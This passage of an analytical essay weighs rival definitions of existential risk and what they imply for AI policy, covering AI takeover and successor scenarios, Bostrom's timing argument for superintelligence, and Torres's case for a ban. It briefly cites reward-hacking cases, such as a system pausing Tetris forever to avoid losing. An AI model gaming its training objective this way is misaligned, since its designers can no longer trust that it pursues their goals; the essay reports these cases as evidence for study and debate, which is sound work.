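Suppose each generation votes against developing technology further, without binding the next, and this continues until Earth loses its oceans. On Balwit's reading nothing has gone wrong, because nobody ever took the choice away, but under Bostrom's 2013 classification humanity has permanently stagnated. Balwit is therefore proposing quite an attractive amendment to the definition. Ord's view is closer to hers than Bostrom's is, but even he objects to an *irrevocable* decision to give up technological progress, so Belfield's example avoids his objection only if later generations remain free to change their minds.

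Torres calls the long reflection one of the silliest ideas they have come across, but doesn't say why. Cremer and Kemp object that we are supposed to deal with existential risks, which are threats to our potential, before the long reflection, but the long reflection is supposed to tell us what our potential is. They ask how we would know that we had reached existential security.

Cremer and Kemp accept that the circularity is only partial. An asteroid strike would remove many good options on any view of what is good, and almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter. Other decisions are harder to postpone. A transhumanist sees slower technological progress as a risk, while someone else sees faster progress as the risk, and technology has to progress at some speed in the meantime. Cremer and Kemp also ask who "we" are in Ord's claim that if we steer humanity to safety, we will have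 time to think.

They also suspect that the neutrality is not real, because Ord writes admiringly about transhumanism and space settlement in the last chapter of *The Precipice*. Balwit replies that Ord meant the chapter as inspiration, not as a plan. This is fair to Ord, but it leaves the problem of deciding how fast to go before anyone has agreed on a goal.

### What Torres's targets wrote

Balwit also accuses Torres of quoting selectively. Two of the disputed passages are by Bostrom, and in both the context supports Balwit more than Torres, though not completely.

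Torres quoted Bostrom as making the reduction of existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". The sentence, from a 2003 paper about the cost of delaying space settlement, begins "For standard utilitarians". Leaving out those words turns a claim about what one theory implies into a recommendation. Bostrom goes on to say that for a person-affecting utilitarian, if nobody alive today is likely to benefit from settling the universe, existential risk is "a very important but not completely dominating concern", comparable in scale to poverty and disease. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, cites the same line but keeps the restriction to utilitarians.

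Bostrom often explores views he doesn't hold. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), for example, he reasons from a person-affecting stance, but he told a critic of the paper that he would not argue that this stance was the correct one.

Torres replies that their target is the view Bostrom sets out, whether or not Bostrom believes it. That is a legitimate target, but it makes the missing words, "for standard utilitarians", matter even more, because they identify the premise Torres wants to reject. Torres could have made better use of the rest of the 2003 paper, where Bostrom says you needn't be a utilitarian to agree with him about the size of the loss. It is enough if a significant part of what you value adds up across people and doesn't fade much with time. So the missing words are a real restriction, but the underlying argument applies to more moral views than Balwit's correction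 suggests.

The other passage is from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Bostrom distinguishes existential catastrophes, which are irreversible, from a collapse of civilisation that the survivors could eventually repair. He calls such a collapse "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres quoted this as evidence of indifference to anything short of an existential catastrophe. In the next sentence, Bostrom writes that "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". He adds in a note that a theory of value is needed to say how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than an event that killed 99 per cent of humanity but allowed for recovery.

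Torres should have quoted the next sentence, because leaving it out was misleading about Bostrom's attitude to massacres. Torres's defence is that "unimaginably bad" does "virtually zero work" in Bostrom's thinking, whereas maxipok does a lot. This has some merit as a point about what maxipok counts. If two policies leave the same chance of an existential catastrophe, but one of them will kill a billion people, maxipok gives no reason to prefer the other. Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb, and anyone can add that killing a billion people is wrong, but that judgement has to come from outside the rule.

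A similar argument concerns Nick Beckstead's claim that saving lives in rich countries may do more for the long-term future than saving lives in poor ones. Balwit points out that the claim holds only "all else being equal", and that all else isn't equal, since donations go further in poor countries. Torres answers that the theory has already gone wrong if only practical facts keep it from that conclusion, and that we would think the same of a theory under which we should kill babies if there weren't good practical reasons not to.

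In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, the writer Ozy Brennan complains more broadly about how Torres attributes views to people. Brennan thinks the TESCREAL label has some use. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants can and should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant might find very similar. But people can share the assumptions of a debate without holding every view in it, and Brennan says Torres writes as if anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas behind the acronym accepts them all. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists.

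This criticism seriously weakens the claim that people who worry about existential risk want posthumans to replace us. It has less effect on the argument about the definition, which depends on what Bostrom wrote, not on how many people agree with him. Brennan also says that the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts, such as how likely AI is to kill us, and that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". That may well be true of the choice between working on AI and working on climate change. But facts about AI can't settle whether 800 million contented years at our present level of technology would be a catastrophe.

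### Does the species matter?

Bostrom writes in a note to *The Future of Humanity* that the end of *Homo sapiens* may not be an existential disaster if we have by then developed intelligent life that "continues and expands on what we valued in old biological humanity". Belfield says that the time of someone's birth is as morally irrelevant as their race or nationality, and Balwit thinks that every sentient being deserves consideration. Both views extend easily to the principle behind Bostrom's note, that species doesn't matter in itself.

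Finneron-Burns takes this seriously, and at first seems to be heading for the same conclusion. The virus that destroys everyone's reason is one of several cases in which the species outlives what people value in it. In another, a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. In a third, everyone who will ever live has a wretched life. Finneron-Burns therefore agrees with Bostrom that the survival of the species isn't enough.

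They disagree about machines. Uploaded minds or conscious AIs might take our place and reason, make art and flourish at least as well as we do. Finneron-Burns says that anyone who still objects has to explain what is so special about human bodies, and takes an answer from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It can matter *to us* that humans write the music, because we feel kinship with our own kind, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos. Finneron-Burns therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and concludes that intelligent life continuing without us would be no better than our extinction.

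Kinship can give people reasons. Parents who wouldn't exchange their child for a more gifted one aren't making a mistake about value. But people have also used loyalty to their own kind to excuse racism, so Finneron-Burns needs to say why a species is more like a family than like a race. Kinship also may not stop at the species boundary, since many people would probably feel closer to their own genetically enhanced grandchild than to an unenhanced stranger. "No better" is also a very strong claim, since it implies that a universe full of happy minds is no improvement on an empty one.

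Torres has an answer that doesn't depend on bodies or kinship. They ask whether people exist in order to produce value, or value exists in order to benefit people. If we are only containers for well-being, nothing is lost when better containers replace us. But if well-being matters because it is good *for someone*, creating a happier person doesn't make up for destroying an existing one. This is a strong objection to any replacement that involves killing us. It doesn't apply to a gradual, voluntary succession in which nobody is destroyed, where the only remaining objection is something like Finneron-Burns's appeal to kinship.

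### Would another definition help?

If the trouble lies in Bostrom's wording, perhaps different wording would remove it. Four candidates classify the disputed cases as follows:

| What happens | Extinction of *Homo sapiens* only | Bostrom (2013) | Loss of expected value | End of humanity, as Finneron-Burns defines it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, leaving no successors | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the future would have been good | Yes |
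| A tyranny makes every life wretched for ever | No | Yes | Yes, if such lives have little or no value | Yes |
| Flourishing machines replace us | Yes | No | Depends on what has value | Yes |
| We freely choose to live well with today's technology | No | Yes | Depends on what has value | No |

An extinction-only definition would still count human extinction as an existential catastrophe, but not a contented civilisation that stops advancing. Balwit says that some longtermists already prefer to concentrate on extinction because it is a clear case. However, this definition would also exclude even the worst imaginable tyranny if humanity survived under it.

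The expected-value definition shifts the disagreement to what we should value. Someone who gives nearly all the weight to humans living human lives can use it to call humanity's replacement a catastrophe, and a transhumanist can use it to say the opposite. A strict equivalence theorist would have trouble using it at all, because on that view a painless extinction loses nothing. Cremer and Kemp see this flexibility as a disadvantage. Bostrom at least named technological maturity openly, so readers could reject it. With a vaguer word like "value" or "potential", researchers may make the same assumptions without noticing.

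Finneron-Burns's definition gives the verdicts that Torres seems to want in all four cases. It does so by defining "humanity" according to a particular view of what is valuable, so anyone who would welcome conscious machines as our successors will reject it. Taken strictly, it would also count the slow evolution of *Homo sapiens* into a wiser species, which Torres once thought desirable, as the end of humanity.

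Cremer and Kemp would stop trying to get one definition to do everything. They propose dividing the subject into four:

- the study of what causes global catastrophes and how likely they are
- the study of how likely humans are to go extinct
- extinction ethics, which asks what would be good or bad about extinction
- existential ethics, which asks what kinds of society are worth having, now and in the far future

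Extinction here means the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, partly because researchers can ask existing humans what they want. Two people could then agree on the probability that our species will die out this century, even if one hopes for posthuman successors and the other dreads them. Existential ethics would cover permanent tyranny, and Cremer and Kemp suggest that it start with dystopias that most theories of value would reject. The contented plateau would no longer count as a "risk" unless somebody argued that it was bad.

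This would make the disagreement easier to see and help prevent journalists' common mistake of reporting Ord's one in six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. But a government dividing its money between preventing extinction and preventing tyranny would still need to compare how bad the two are, which it can't do from probability estimates alone. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis is always partly a matter of values, and they want the public to have a say in those values. The public's views are not yet clear. In the surveys they cite, support for adding people to the future depends on the context, and agreement with the experts depends heavily on how the researchers frame the question.

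## What the dispute changes about AI risk

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no successors and would be an existential catastrophe under almost any definition. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could kill everyone and become our successor, or it could leave us alive with no say in our own future. The definitions differ much more on these two outcomes than on the asteroid.

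In the first three columns below, "yes" means the outcome is an existential catastrophe. The last column gives Torres's view of how bad the outcome would be. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended.

| AI future | Bostrom (2013) | Loss of expected value | Extinction of *Homo sapiens* only | Torres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI kills everyone and creates nothing of value | Yes | Yes, if our future would have been good | Yes | Terrible |
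| AI kills everyone, and its flourishing, conscious successors remain | No, if their future counts as desirable | Depends on what has value | Yes | Terrible |
| Humans dwindle peacefully, and such successors follow | No, on the same condition | Depends on what has value | Yes | Not bad on an equivalence view, but against their humanism |
| A permanent ban on superintelligence and enhancement, under which people live well | Yes | Depends on what has value and how risky the alternative is | No | Welcome |
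| A permanent AI-enabled dictatorship | Yes | Yes, if life under it has little value | No | Bad for the people who live under it |

The first outcome is bad on all four views. Torres points out that even most pro-extinctionists, who think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, would call the killing terrible.

The second outcome involves just as many killings, so for Torres it is just as bad. Bostrom's verdict depends on the word "desirable". A civilisation founded on eight billion murders is arguably not desirable, however happy its members are. The successors also have to be conscious, and it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of that in advance. Developers who wrongly believed that their AI was conscious would underestimate what was at stake.

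An equivalence theorist thinks extinction is bad only because of the dying, and so faces a different difficulty if the AI kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Torres says the verdict may depend on whether death harms the person who dies. Epicurus thought it didn't, and an equivalence theorist who agreed with him would struggle to say what was bad about the event. Most people think death harms us, and they would still call the event very bad.

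The definitions disagree most about the ban on developing superintelligence. Suppose that a future with safe superintelligence is worth 100, a good human future under the ban is worth 40, and extinction is worth 0. If developing superintelligence carries a 20 per cent chance of extinction, expected value is 80 without the ban and 40 with it, so the ban could be a catastrophe. At a 60 per cent chance, expected value is 40 either way. At 90 per cent, it is 10 without the ban and 40 with it, so the ban could avert a catastrophe.

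Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, a ban on advanced AI that really lasted for ever would be an existential catastrophe however dangerous the AI was, because it would be permanent stagnation. His maxipok rule, which says to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would therefore favour developing AI even if it were 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, since that leaves a 1 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and the ban leaves none. Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so Bostrom need not follow it here, but this result is a serious objection to putting extinction and a contented plateau in the same category. A ban that later generations could lift would avoid the problem.

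An extinction-only definition of existential risk leaves out a dictatorship in which everyone stays alive. Equivalence views don't help, because they are also about extinction. Anyone can condemn the dictatorship for what it does to its subjects, but a government that used "existential risk" only for extinction would have to classify it as something else.

### What prevention is worth

How much priority AI deserves depends mainly on whose lives count. Replacing Bostrom's conservative figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives with the roughly 8.2 billion people now alive gives much smaller numbers:

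| Cut in the probability of extinction | Counting 10<sup>16</sup> future lives | Counting 8.2 billion living people |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth of a percentage point (1 in 100 million) | 100 million lives | 82 lives |
| 0.01 percentage points | 1 trillion lives | 820,000 lives |

Leaving out future people makes preventing extinction about 1.2 million times less valuable, but cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points would still save 820,000 lives in expectation. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, a project that achieved this cut would be as good as bed nets if it cost $4.1 billion. A project that cut the risk by only one millionth of a percentage point would have to cost no more than $410,000. If all 10<sup>16</sup> lives count, the larger cut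 would be worth $5 quadrillion, dozens of times what the world produces in a year.

Thorstad thinks the big numbers are misleading even if we accept the total view. For 10<sup>16</sup> people to live, humanity has to survive for ten million centuries. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of that, it must keep the risk in each century below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, around 100,000 times higher. A seemingly tiny cut in overall risk therefore requires an enormous fall in the risk in every century, and we have little influence over most of them.

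If the risk stayed at 20 per cent per century, humanity would survive only four more centuries on average (0.8 + 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.8<sup>3</sup> + … = 4). With Bostrom's assumed population of a billion, that would mean 4 billion future lives instead of 10<sup>16</sup>. The number would still be huge if the risk soon fell to a very low level and stayed there, as some longtermists expect. The calculation for living people doesn't depend on this assumption, because it covers only what happens in their lifetimes.

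Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask whether prevention would be worth the money to Americans alone. They propose a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They assume that it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The calculation then goes as follows:

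1. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

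About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who were already alive in 2025. The programme passes the test even if benefits to foreigners and people not yet born are excluded.

The 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar because the programme would have to prevent a catastrophe in only one of every thousand worlds that fit our evidence. The case for the AI work depends less on this guess, because that work accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost. At the same valuation, its benefits to living Americans would cover its cost if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 52,000.

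The longtermist argument would justify far more spending. Shulman and Thornley see this as a drawback in using it to guide governments, because voters would not accept deep cuts to pensions and medical care for minuscule reductions in risk. If future people don't count, the case weakens mainly for spending on things like refuges, which would save few people alive today but could let survivors rebuild civilisation. Refuges could still get some money if people cared enough about the future to pay for them. If each American paid $5 a year, the budget would be $1.65 billion.

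Leaving out future people also changes how AI compares with other dangers. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which give AI a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and nuclear war a 0.1 per cent chance. By that measure, AI is a hundred times as big a problem as nuclear war. But Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5 per cent. If we count deaths, and assume that an AI catastrophe would kill about as many people as a nuclear war, the ratio falls to two to one. It would fall further if some AI catastrophes left most people alive but powerless.

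### The case for haste

Counting only living people can even favour building superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, points out that about 170,000 of them die every day. Bostrom supposes that we have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give us medicine good enough to extend this to 1,400. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, our life expectancy goes up as long as

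(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

These are the points at which expected lifespan breaks even, not risks that Bostrom recommends taking. He then considers waiting while safety research progresses, and allows for people who wouldn't accept a coin flip between death and a doubled lifespan. In many of these models, it is best to reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom warns in the preface that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall, and that he has set aside the analysis based on existential risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

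This is awkward for Torres, because the premise they use against longtermism, that possible people have no claim on us, removes one of the best reasons for patience. If the far future counts, a delay of several decades is a tiny loss by comparison and may be well worth accepting for a small gain in safety. The delay harms those who would otherwise have lived to benefit from the medicine.

Torres could reply that killing people is worse than failing to save them, or doubt that the medicine would ever arrive. Consent also matters, because Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and a patient can refuse surgery but people could not opt out of the launch. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do, so any launch date would subject a large part of humanity to a gamble chosen by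 others.

### Torres's own view of the danger

Torres has consistently taken the possibility of extinction by AI seriously. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) defended research on AI safety against the sceptic Michael Shermer. Torres (2022) went further in *How AI could accidentally extinguish humankind*, a Washington Post article of 31 August 2022, imagining a superintelligence that we told to bring about world peace and that did so by launching every nuclear weapon. The article concluded that AI research "must slow down, or even pause", and that governments should step in if researchers wouldn't do this (quoted in Tangermann, *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*).

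In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, more than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Torres argued in Salon that most readers would take "extinction" to mean the end of our species, but that some notable signatories cared only about losing the posthuman future. Torres conceded that not every signatory thought this way.

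The ambiguity makes little difference to the danger the signatories had most in mind. If a misaligned AI killed everyone and made paperclips, people who want to preserve *Homo sapiens* and people who want posthuman successors would both lose everything they hoped for. Both groups can therefore sign the same statement in good faith. They would come into conflict only if a safe superintelligence became possible.

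In a 2025 bioethics paper, Torres is more doubtful about the danger itself. They describe a superintelligence killing everyone within a week, but say they are "quite skeptical" of the arguments behind such scenarios. They dismiss *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how AI might lead to catastrophe, as mostly science fiction. They point out that adding details to a story makes it more believable but less probable.

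Three months later, Torres reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for a halt to the race to superintelligence. In the review, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Truthdig), Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone by default, but doubts that we are anywhere close to building one. This is consistent with the bioethics paper if that paper's scepticism is mainly about whether and when such a machine will arrive.

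Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop work on superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. Torres quotes a 2024 report from their institute saying that never building it "would be tragic and would squander a great deal of potential". Torres wants a permanent ban. The two sides want much the same policy as long as nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe.

Torres's main argument for permanence is that no one could guarantee control of a system that keeps rewriting itself. They cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares a permanent guarantee of safety to a perpetual motion machine. They conclude that superintelligence would inevitably destroy us, or any posthumans we became. But this doesn't follow from the lack of a guarantee. A risk of 1 per cent per century that never fell would eventually make disaster almost certain, whereas one that started at 1 per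 cent and halved every century would add up to less than 2 per cent over all time. Torres needs to show that the risk wouldn't fall in this way.

Their other argument is that a *controllable* superintelligence would also end our species, because its owners would use it to create posthumans who would displace us. This makes the dispute over definitions important to the case for the ban. If flourishing successors are an acceptable outcome, solving the control problem removes the main reason for the ban. If they aren't, the ban has to continue even after engineers have solved that problem.

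### Motives and evidence

A warning about AI can be true even if the people giving it have bad motives. In the review, Torres accepts that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill us, despite detesting the future that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. Readers can also assess some of the evidence without taking the researchers' word for it or knowing what they think about posthumans. Shulman and Thornley list experiments in which AI systems did what their training rewarded instead of what their designers wanted. One system paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another was trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level, but when researchers moved the coin, they found that the system had learned to go right instead. These are small failures in old systems, and they don't show that a superintelligence would kill anyone.

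Motives matter more when we have to trust somebody's judgement. Ord's figure of 10 per cent and Yudkowsky's of over 95 per cent are estimates, not measured frequencies. A company that warns of its product's terrifying power may also be advertising the product. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the history of technology suggests the greatest danger comes from the people who control it. This factual claim could be right under any definition of existential risk.

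People's motives for warning about AI risk matter most for what happens after the warning. Someone who fears only that the wrong successors will replace humanity will want to choose the right ones, and the rest of us have good reason to ask who would choose them.

### How many people want to be replaced?

Torres argued in July 2025 that pro-extinctionism had moved close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley. Their evidence includes the following:

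- The investor Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive.
- Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, said he had met many people working in AI who thought it would be good to "wipe out people".
- Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion on AI as a "worthy successor" to humanity. Faggella said that founders and researchers from all the top Western laboratories attended.
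- Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, has called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

This shows that some influential people hold the view and can discuss it openly, but not how common it is. Thiel did eventually answer yes, and told the interviewer that he would rather keep his body than become a computer program. Lanier gave an impression, not a count, and people go to symposia for many reasons. Page didn't say in his remark what should happen to the humans. Torres also counts Altman among the supporters of "digital eugenics", partly because he signed up to have his brain preserved for uploading, but someone can hope to upload their own mind without wanting machines to take over from everyone else.

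The subject has since reached a wider audience. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls these people "AI successionists" and argues for a new humanism before they win. Torres warned in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (July 2026) that many of us are getting used to the push to digitise everything, including humanity. If that is right, replacement might not need many committed supporters. Still, in a 2023 survey that Torres reported in Truthdig, 55 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.
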